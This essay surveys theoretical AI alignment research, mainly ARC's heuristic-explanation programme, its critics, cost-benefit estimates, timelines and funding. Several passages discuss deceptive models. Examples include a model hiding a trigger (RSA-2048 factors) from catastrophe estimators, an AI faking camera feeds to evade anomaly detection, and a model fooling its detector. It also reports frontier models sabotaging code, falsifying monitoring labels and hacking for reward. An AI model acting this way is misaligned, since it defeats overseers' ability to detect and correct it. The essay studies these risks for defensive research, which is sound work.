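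Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. Treating the primality of $n$ and $n+2$ as independent gives an estimate of about 6,200 twin pairs below a million. Mathematicians then correct this estimate for the ways the two numbers are related. If $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$, which doubles the chance that both are prime. Two numbers that differ by 2 are also less likely than two independently chosen numbers to both avoid being multiples of 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/4. Making the same correction for every other prime gives an estimate of about 8,250, close to the true number of 8,169.

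Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians generally find this argument convincing. It is not a guarantee, because there could be a further correlation nobody has noticed. ARC hopes that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason, and that adding this reason to the argument corrects the estimate. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. Mathematicians have never had a formal language for such arguments. By 2025 ARC had postponed its attempt to create one for all of mathematics and was concentrating on neural networks.

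### The no-coincidence conjecture

The principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC stated a precise special case about random logic circuits. Aaronson gives a version for neural networks, in which the network takes $2n$ bits as input and returns $n$ numbers. The property of interest is that no input makes all $n$ numbers negative.

A network with random weights hardly ever has this property. Each number is negative about half the time, so an output is bad with probability $2^{-n}$. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs, so we should expect about $2^n$ bad outputs. If the outputs are independent, the chance of having none is

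$$\big(1-2^{-n}\big)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, there are about a million inputs and about 1,024 expected bad outputs, so the chance of having none is about 1 in $10^{445}$.

According to the conjecture, a network that has the property anyway must have it for a reason that can be stated briefly. More precisely, there is an efficient verifier that takes as input a network and a proposed explanation. For every network with the property, the verifier accepts some short explanation, while for 99% of random networks it accepts none. The explanation does not have to be a proof, because the verifier may accept explanations for up to 1% of random networks, nearly all of which lack the property.

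Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which random networks have nearly independent outputs, since the calculation above depends on that. They followed two inputs through the layers. If the signals that reach a neuron from the two inputs have correlation $k$, then in a very wide network the correlation one layer later is

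$$C(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies) and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation $k$. When $k=0$, the numerator is the square of the average of $\sigma(z)$. Uncorrelated signals therefore stay uncorrelated only if that average is zero. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, for any nonlinear $\sigma$ with zero average, correlations die away as the network gets deeper, and that otherwise they don't.

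The common activation function ReLU, which returns $\max(0,z)$, fails this test because its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$. Signals that start uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a deep enough network, nearly every input leads to the same output. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU solves the problem, and small correlations then shrink by about 27% per layer. (Aaronson's blog post gives this constant as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, but the paper has the correct value.) The function tanh already has an average of zero.

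The theorem uses an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, and it may require networks exponentially wider than they are deep. The paper states the conjecture for $n$-bit inputs, which would give a random network only one bad output on average. About 37% of random networks would then have none, so the property would not be rare. Aaronson's version avoids this by using $2n$-bit inputs.

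Aaronson acknowledges that the theorem only makes it possible to ask the question properly. He is sceptical of the conjecture and suspects that networks with the property may usually have it for some inscrutable reason. If he is right, such networks may have no short explanations for interpretability researchers to find. The conjecture would be somewhat encouraging for interpretability if true, but a short explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it.

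### Rare catastrophes

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how explanations could make a model safer. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a slow and careful AI system that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They could search for distributions of inputs on which catastrophes are more likely, and train the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. To do this they need to know how likely a catastrophe is, which they can't learn from random testing if catastrophes are so rare that none occurs in the tests.

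Understanding the model could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see one, which would take 32 years at a billion samples per second. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million samples each, or a few million for a steadier estimate.

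The estimate is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Developers would need to know enough about the model to rule out such a connection. They would also have to trust the detector, which takes the place of a specification. ARC concedes that a model smarter than the detector might learn to fool it, and treats that as a separate problem.

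In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested two kinds of method for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. For prompts from a simple distribution, they estimated how often a model would pick a particular unlikely token. One kind, importance sampling, draws prompts that make the token more likely and then corrects for the bias. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

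This result was disappointing for ARC because the second approach was closer to its own ideas. Importance sampling looks for prompts that produce the rare output, so it may fail when nobody can find any. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, praises the experiments in *Low Probability Estimation* but calls them a negative result for ARC's methods.

### The matching sampling principle

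In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that for every network architecture there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ that predicts average outputs at least as well as random sampling does, in about the same time, if it has a good explanation of the network. The estimator receives the network's weights $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ of roughly the same length as the weights, a context $c$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It may take about as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and its error must satisfy

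$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\;\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

where $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output. The right-hand side is the error of an estimate from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The context is a part of the input that stays fixed while the rest, $x$, varies. ARC added it because the explanation could otherwise simply contain the answer. An explanation that works for random contexts has to be informative about the network in general.

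The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose it checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs, and the network returns 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate that the average output is 1. A mechanistic estimator must return $100/2^n$ if the explanation gives it no reason to expect anything but 0 on the other inputs. This rule would be strange in ordinary statistics, but it makes sense for a model that might behave well only because it is being tested. It applies to every part of the network, so the estimator also can't assume that a single neuron will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle can guide research but is not a conjecture that someone could prove.

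ARC believes the principle because, in its view, a pattern too large to be a coincidence must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1, a simple heuristic argument predicts an average of 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. With $2^{100}$ inputs, a gap of that size can't be chance. One possible cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation that identifies those ten bits lets the estimator check every combination, which takes fewer runs than sampling.

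ARC aims only to match sampling for networks in general, because some are so close to random that no method could do much better. It expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure. The example with three conditions makes this plausible, but the principle does not imply it.

### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's clearest success so far is a method called cumulant propagation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) uses it to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) without running the network on any input. An MLP is a plain neural network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

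Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian, and are zero if it is exactly Gaussian. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known because the inputs are Gaussian.
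2. Calculate how the next layer's weights change the cumulants. This step is exact for the cumulants that the method tracks.
3. Approximate the activation function with polynomials, and use them to calculate the new cumulants up to some maximum order $K$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer, and return the average.

For a single ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian input, the average output can be calculated without sampling and is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. Deeper in the network, the signals are no longer exactly Gaussian. But in a wide network with random weights, each neuron sums many small, nearly independent contributions, so its input is close to Gaussian and the higher cumulants are small corrections. In effect, the method assumes independence and then adds the most important correlations.

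Wu and colleagues proved that, for random networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor of about $n$ when the required error is small enough, where $n$ is the network's width. The guarantee is average-case in two ways, because the method estimates the average output over random inputs and the theorem bounds the average error over random weights. The method could therefore still fail badly on a few networks, and the theorem does not identify them.

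Experiments with ReLU networks agreed with the theory. At a width of 256, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for those with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that it would do better again in wider networks. The researchers measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations, not elapsed time. In their current software, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time.

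The experiment most relevant to safety estimated the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that a neuron returns 1 when its input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding the threshold. They compared their method with taking 5,695 random samples, which required about the same amount of computation. That many samples can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, where sampling becomes less accurate than always guessing zero. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 2 in a million. It outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

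This is what ARC wanted, an informative estimate of an event that testing would almost certainly miss. But the event is a number crossing a threshold in an untrained network, and the inputs come from a simple known distribution.

### From random weights to trained ones

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also use them for training. Wu and colleagues trained a small network, with eight neurons per layer, to imitate a random one with sixteen. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent on random samples, possibly because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random with every step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not work for the whole of training.

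Training causes difficulties even in very simple networks. In 2025 ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. The trained weights can make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones, so a method that drops the high-order ones may leave out the most important terms. ARC instead uses tables of polynomial coefficients to describe the function the network computes, and supplies those tables as the explanation. The average output then depends on an infinite sum of combinations of the tables. ARC could approximate that sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous, and reported substantial but incomplete progress on a more efficient method. A deeper network with every layer trained has much more structure to describe.

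A 2026 account by an ARC researcher describes how the programme is supposed to get from random networks to trained ones. The basic principle now covers the average case over random networks. Any structure that training adds is supplied as advice, another word for the explanation $\pi$. An algorithm running alongside training would record each new piece of structure and add it to the advice. Developers would use the resulting estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to lower it. ARC hopes that producing the advice would take no more compute than training the model, so the total compute would at most roughly double.

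The finished weights might be obfuscated, in which case nobody could recover the structure by reading them. An algorithm that tracked the structure as it formed during training would not need to recover it from the weights. This approach avoids the hardness theorems about finished programs, because the analyst also has access to the training process. It is less reassuring about models from other companies, unless those companies let someone observe training.

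The account describes the advice as a way to turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. A trained network is very unusual among all random networks, but it may be typical of some narrower distribution. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is an example. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a list of random numbers determine every weight. Nearly all the structure in the weights must therefore come from a short program, although running it takes as long as training did. Useful advice might include longer programs that produce the same weights more quickly.

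These ideas are far from an algorithm, and the researcher writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The researcher adds that further failure to find even simple examples would be a serious warning sign. In 2021 ARC wanted an algorithm that would work whatever training produced. Its proofs now cover untrained networks, and its goal of handling every trained network depends on ideas it hasn't proved.

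### Facts with no explanation inside the network

After leaving ARC, Matolcsi published a series of objections in 2025. He thought the most serious problem was empirical regularities, meaning facts that a model learned from its data. When GPT-2 sees "Barack", it predicts "Obama". The full reason involves American political history, which nobody expects to find in the weights, so an explanation has to assume that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". But an explanation might then also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. Such an explanation would not reveal that a model was behaving well for strategic reasons, which is the case ARC most wants to detect.

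Matolcsi's second objection was about how an algorithm should divide its effort among the things it could explain, a problem he calls capacity allocation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. An algorithm that looks for the deepest explanation might put all its effort into rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and never explain why the model behaves well.

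Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, conceded much of this. He thought the research was best justified by a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which he expected to be useful for something. At first he thought this might not require solving the problem of empirical regularities. After more discussion he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still thought the problem would be easier to solve once a working theory of explanations existed.

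Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, has since given a bolder answer, though he puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%. He said ARC used to consider accepting some facts about computation without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. He agreed that this was dangerous, because "the model tells the truth" could be accepted in the same way. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only if they are about data from the outside world. For a chess program, that means using its workings to predict how much losing a queen lowers its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a batch of games.

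This is an improvement because it gives ARC a test it can fail. A chess program's environment contains no outside facts, so ARC could not blame a failure there on empirical regularities. But it also makes the task harder, and nobody has come close to making such a prediction for a program that plays chess well.

Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer has to choose what to explain about the network. It would build one explanation of the whole model during training, about as large as the model, and let the estimator's computation handle unimportant details. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to learn, and he wants these to be roughly the facts that the model has learned. Simple facts should be preferable to complicated ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so a method that favours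 simple facts should not accept it without explanation. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a measure of simplicity that ARC has not yet tested on a trained model.

Learning from data also seems to conflict with the rule against trusting samples. ARC answers that gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the outside world that way. Developers can therefore use samples to estimate, for example, how often people ask for homework help, as long as they don't judge the model by its record on those samples.

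Even so, correlations in the data can make an estimate useless. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together about 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about that. ARC replied that an estimate need only be as good as the model's implicit knowledge. That might be enough to catch a model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm, because such a model needs some idea of when one will come, but it is not enough to predict how often an ordinary malfunction will occur.

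### Triggers too rare to measure

A deceptive model could also choose a signal that nobody can include in a test. In an example of Christiano's that Matolcsi repeats, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody has managed to factor. A random number of the right length has about a 1 in $10^{308}$ chance of being one of those factors. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give an extremely small probability of catastrophe, and any practical estimator would have an error far larger than that, so training the model to reduce the estimate would hardly affect its plan.

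ARC accepts that this would need a more sophisticated version of the method, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one. Hilton listed small estimates getting lost in noise among the objections that concerned him most. The example is extreme, but a model trying to avoid detection would have reason to pick an extreme signal. Accurate estimates of one-in-a-million events, which ARC can now make for random networks, might therefore catch accidents and careless deception but miss a model that plans around the test.

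### Detecting the wrong reason

ARC also plans to use explanations to detect when a model gets its usual result for an unusual reason. This use would not depend on how rare the trigger is. In the training examples with the vault, nobody tampers with the cameras, so they show a diamond because the diamond is there. If the AI system later steals the diamond and feeds the cameras an identical fake picture, the explanation from training no longer fits. An automatic check could then block the system's actions.

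In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi describes the difficulty that an unusual reason may be harmless. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI system protects the diamond with its own swarm. The diamond is still in the vault, but for a reason that never came up in training. Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar type of drill would set off a false alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations. Defining the usual reason more broadly would reduce false alarms but could miss a betrayal. For example, a model that always does whatever gains it the most power in the long run has the same reason for behaving well in training as for turning on its developers later.

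ARC suggested telling the cases apart by removing some of the AI system's actions and predicting what the cameras would then show. If the system had faked the pictures from two cameras, removing half of its actions might leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half of an honest system's actions might let the thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree. However, if the thief were also tampering with the cameras, removing half of an honest system's defences could leave one camera under the thief's control, and the pictures would disagree although the system had done nothing wrong. Matolcsi reported that ARC had no solution to this problem.

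A working detector of this kind would address both deceptive alignment and models that exploit flaws in their scoring. But an ARC researcher concedes in the 2026 account that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

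## Is this kind of theory a better use of effort than the alternatives?

Anyone who works on worst-case theory could instead run experiments, study how training shapes networks, or help developers apply existing safety methods, so even a promising theory programme can be the wrong choice. Christiano made an unusually explicit comparison in August 2026, when he explained why he had passed up other options to lead ARC. He gave figures, which readers who disagree can replace with their own.

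### Christiano's estimate

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover, and that doing the work now makes success significantly more likely. Counting some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

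He does not show how he combined these figures, but a simple product gives the same result:

$$\text{risk removed}=b\times t\times s\times c\times m .$$

Here $b$ is the chance that existing methods break down, $t$ is the chance of a takeover if they do, and $s$ is ARC's chance of success. $c$ is the share of that risk that success would remove, and $m$ is the share of the benefit that would be lost if nobody did the work now. From Christiano's figures, $b$ is about 25% and $s$ is 10%. If we assume $t$ is 40%, $c$ is 80% and $m$ is 50%, the product is 0.4 percentage points.

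| Change to these figures | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| $b$ is 20% or 30% | 0.32 or 0.48 |
| $b$ is 80% | 1.28 |
| $t$ is 80% | 0.80 |
| $s$ is 1% | 0.04 |
| $c$ is 20% | 0.10 |
| $m$ is 10% | 0.08 |

Christiano's uncertainty about $b$ hardly matters, but reasonable people could disagree about $s$ by a factor of ten. ARC's success depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. His evidence for the second is that mathematicians have both found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand, so gradient descent might be able to find explanations for the behaviour it has found. But mathematicians mostly study patterns that a person can notice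 and describe, so their record may make explanation look easier than it is for a network with a trillion weights.

The value of $c$ depends on what developers could do with a complete explanation. One reader objected that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the situation, so the weights alone can't determine which behaviour counts as aligned. Christiano answered a similar question by suggesting that developers could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. He expects that probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can hide the takeover even from an investigation. This approach avoids defining alignment, but it covers only harm that investigators would recognise. For the harder cases, Christiano says he has some ideas but is "far from a complete story".

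The case for a high $m$ is that people will be too busy later. Christiano expects that if existing methods fail, efforts to buy time would yield months or years, and he thinks even a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve. Immediate threats would take up most of people's attention, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that only looks good. He also doubts that waiting would teach researchers much. He sees only a difference of scale between a model that tries to earn a reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and one that would try to take over a government.

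The product leaves out possible harm. Another reader warned that if researchers found compact explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks, developers could probably use them to build capable systems more cheaply.

### What the estimate implies

ARC is a small organisation, and Christiano claims that very few projects with similar resources can offer a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. If fifty projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, a total risk of 20% would fall to about 7%.

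He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would reduce the expected effort. Suppose the whole project would take four years, with a 50% chance of discovering after one year that it can't work. The expected effort is then 2.5 years of work instead of 4. ARC has a suitable test in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, one of which has only 432 weights. Christiano says that explaining them would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training does. Few theoretical programmes have an early test like this, though it only saves effort if people act on the result.

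Christiano says the main argument against his own choice is that developers are not pushing existing methods to their limits, so it may be more useful to apply those methods better. By the figures above, 10 of the 20 points of risk come from cases where existing methods could have worked but developers fell short. Removing one twenty-fifth of those 10 points would reduce risk as much as ARC's whole contribution. Whether someone could do more there depends on the person. A mathematician outside the AI companies, for example, has little influence over how carefully those companies monitor their models.

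One critic of the essay thinks Christiano is too optimistic about existing methods. The critic believes that most of what companies call alignment is rewarding models in settings vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that no method in use has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. Someone who agreed might set $b$ at 80%, which would make ARC's work look about three times as valuable, but might also think that nobody could finish such work in time.

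### A science of what training produces

Researchers can divide their effort between this kind of theory and the alternatives. Christiano thinks scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods such as ARC's. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) proposes one version of that science. Most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines what the network does on new inputs. The paper argues that alignment requires a mathematical theory of both steps.

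Its main example comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. Suppose the training data fit one complicated, aligned solution best, but a simpler, misaligned solution fits almost as well. A Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they explain the data, does not always prefer the better fit. After $n$ examples, its preference for the simple solution is approximately

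$$\ln\frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{aligned})}\approx \Delta\lambda\,\ln n-\Delta\ell\,n .$$

The simple solution's loss is higher by $\Delta\ell$ per example, but the aligned solution is more complex by $\Delta\lambda$. A solution has low complexity if its weights can vary a lot without making the fit worse. If $\Delta\lambda$ is 50 and $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01, the learner favours the simple solution until it has been trained on about 54,500 examples. If $\Delta\ell$ is only 0.001, that number rises to about 671,000. So even data that specify the right behaviour perfectly can produce the wrong model if the two solutions differ only in rare cases.

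This is a new difficulty for anyone who hopes a good specification would be enough. But the formula holds only for large $n$, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a simple solution that generalised, then settled on a more complex one that memorised. The theory predicts this order, although here the simpler solution was the one people would want.

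The paper also answers the objection that experiments are enough. Engineers built early steam engines by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to require thermodynamics. This is a fair argument for theory, but the theory came after the accidents, which would be too late to prevent a single irreversible failure. To the objection that networks are too complicated to understand, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models. They concede that understanding networks well enough for safety may still be out of reach.

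This kind of theory describes what training usually produces, so it doesn't have to rule out every possible network. That fits Shlegeris's point that gradient descent is not an adversary. *Under the Assumptions* distinguishes theory that has guided practice from theory that has mostly organised what practitioners already knew, and so far singular learning theory is closer to the second kind. It also has to handle reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect the data it learns from.

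In the comments on his essay, Christiano said that ARC differs from other work on generalisation, which usually assumes that developers can change how a model generalises by adjusting training, without making the model much less capable. If every competitive form of reinforcement learning instead produces models that do whatever training rewards, and behave well only for that reason, a better understanding of training might explain the problem without solving it. ARC wants methods that would work even in that case. Researchers can partly test the assumption by varying how they train today's models and checking whether the models generalise differently. The results could inform how much effort to put into ARC's more radical approach.

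### What experiments can offer

Experiments produce results much faster. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two experimental studies for July 2026. In one, researchers documented frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels for AI monitoring and coaching whistleblowers. In the other, researchers trained a language model so that its dual-use knowledge sits in separate modules that developers can switch off.

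Anthropic has also tested AI agents as alignment researchers on ten kinds of failure. For deception, the agents found a method that made a model safer without reducing its abilities. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit with longer conversations, and it did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Of the three theory programmes, only debate has led to experiments of this kind.

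But the agents had a score to improve, and it measured behaviour in tests. A deceptively aligned model would do well on it, and probably in the audit too. The 4.5-fold difference in size is also small compared with the gap that worries Christiano. The result is good evidence that experiments can fix failures people know how to measure, but weak evidence that they can fix other failures.

### Proving what follows from observed regularities

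*A perspective on AI safety* suggests combining the two approaches. Researchers would start from stable observations about large models, such as how performance improves with scale, and state them as assumptions. They would then define a security goal, derive a method that provably meets it under those assumptions, and ask attackers to test the assumptions directly.

Suppose researchers notice that every malware request they test raises some internal signal in a model above 5. They assume this holds for all malware requests and build a filter that blocks anything above 5. The proof that the filter works takes one line. If a malware request gets through with a signal of 3, the assumption was false, and if one gets through with a signal of 7, the software has a bug. When an ordinary filter fails, its developers have no such clue about what to fix.

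Cryptographers treat hardness assumptions this way, but the lattice problems behind modern encryption stay the same from year to year, so decades of failed attacks count as evidence. An observation about one model may not hold for the next, or for the same model after more training. Developers would have to repeat the tests each time, and attackers would have less time to search. An average-case assumption, such as that at most one malware request in 10,000 stays below the threshold, would be easier to test. But the guarantee would be weaker, because attackers would look for the exceptions.

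Even so, this approach suits the current state of the theory. Researchers can use it without first explaining the whole network, and according to the essay, they will likely replace the assumptions with better justified ones over time.

### How long progress has taken

Theoretical programmes in this area have typically needed several years to get from a clear problem to a partial answer.

| Problem | Partial answer | Years | What is still missing |
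|---|---|---|---|
| Linking worst-case and random lattice problems (1996) | Lattice encryption standard (2024) | 28 | A useful concrete bound from the reduction |
| Training networks with differential privacy (2016) | A private model with a billion weights (2025) | 9 | The performance of ordinary models |
| Explaining why large networks generalise (2017) | Informative bounds for language models (2023) | 6 | Guarantees under distribution shift |
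| Learning when no exact hypothesis is true (noted in 2019) | Regret bounds for vague hypotheses (2025) | 6 | An efficient algorithm, and protection from lasting traps |
| Obfuscated arguments in debate (2020) | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | 5 | Evidence that training finds suitable debaters |
| Heuristic explanations of networks (2022) | Estimates for random networks (2026) | 4 | A method for trained networks |

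These intervals are rough, partly because few people worked on some of the problems. They might shrink, as a researcher at ARC wrote that ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since 2022. But each alignment programme in the table still has at least one step left that looks as hard as the previous one, and another four to six years would be a long time by current standards.

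In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Demitri Africa (2026) forecasts AI progress using a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. It tracks the longest tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If the recent trend continues, Africa expects models to complete tasks of four to five days by April 2027. At a faster rate of progress, researchers might be managing mostly AI systems by the middle of that year. The forecast is uncertain because the tasks are mainly in software and AI engineering, and the measure was already close to its limit in March 2026. But if it is even roughly right, theory that takes another five years at the old pace will arrive after the systems it was meant for. Kosoy's agenda is the most at risk of arriving too late, since she expected to have decades.

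### If AI can do the mathematics

The same progress could make theoretical work much faster. When Africa wrote in March 2026, many teams had models that reasoned at the level of a gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The best model solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, up from about 10% a few months earlier.

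Africa guessed that well-defined theoretical work would be automated 6 to 12 months later than experiments, so human theorists would remain essential slightly longer than human experimenters.

Africa's more important claim is that alignment researchers are held up mostly by formalisation, not proofs. Formalisation means turning a vague worry into an exact question. For example, someone has to define deceptive alignment precisely enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered had not found the right questions. An AI system can suggest twenty definitions, but a person still has to judge which one captures the worry. Africa expected AI to make formalisation about twice as fast, with no larger jump within 18 months.

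The gain from automation depends on how much of the work is proof. Suppose proofs take 60% of a six-year project and formalisation takes the rest. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the project still takes about 2.8 years. If formalisation also becomes twice as fast, the project takes about 1.6 years, and even instant proofs would only reduce that to 1.2.

Mistakes in formalisation can also go unnoticed for years. The 2022 definition of a backdoor did not require the backdoor's owner to have an advantage over everyone else, and the first version of prover-estimator debate defined stability in a way that broke its main theorem. A proof checker could have caught the second mistake, but not the first, because the theorem about undetectability was still true.

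Aaronson describes a recent attempt to find the right question. Eric Neyman of ARC asked how much seeing the whole training process would help in explaining a model, and whether a short summary of that process would help as much. Aaronson generalized this to any fast procedure that turns a long input (the training data) into a short output (the model). In his possible counterexample, the data is a very long number $x$, and the model is the remainder when $b^x$ is divided by $N$. If $N$ is 15 and $x$ is 1,003, then dividing $x$ by 8 leaves 3. That 3 is a short summary of $x$, because $b^{1003}$ and $b^3$ leave the same remainder after division by 15 for every $b$ that shares no factor with 15. But if $N$ is the product of two huge primes, nobody knows how to compute such a summary without factoring $N$.

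An AI system might soon settle whether this counterexample works. Deciding what the answer means for neural networks would be harder, since gradient descent may never produce structure hidden in this way.

AI could nevertheless help with formalisation indirectly. When people worked out the consequences of the monotonicity principle in Kosoy's theory, they found that it fit human values poorly. If an AI can derive a definition's consequences in a day, researchers can discard bad definitions much sooner. Africa similarly thinks that tools for turning formal definitions into testable predictions would help most.

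ARC is well placed to use automation and is hiring someone to lead it. A program can score its estimators by comparing them with random sampling, so AI systems could try thousands of ideas without a person judging each one. People still have to check the more ambitious claims. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, one reader offered a tool that supposedly computes the accuracy of the 432-weight network exactly, along with a summary written by an AI model. The code is private, so ARC would have to examine it to find out whether the calculation counts as an explanation in ARC's sense. As such claims become easier to produce, checking them will take more of researchers' time.

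### Who pays for it

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, financed by governments, companies and charities, is the largest public fund to support this kind of theory. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, its advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser, who helped prove the backdoor theorems. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 grants on 20 February 2026. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

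Only part of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment funding goes to theory. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics and learning theory among the supported fields, but also economics and cognitive science. The institute funded about 7% of more than 800 applications. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If the method works at scale, it could narrow the gap between singular learning theory and real training, because theorists would know which solutions it tends to produce.

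The UK AI Security Institute's reasons for funding theory are close to the middle course. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* argues that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as empirical observations. But this funding may not be steady. In February the institute promised another round for the summer. It now says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

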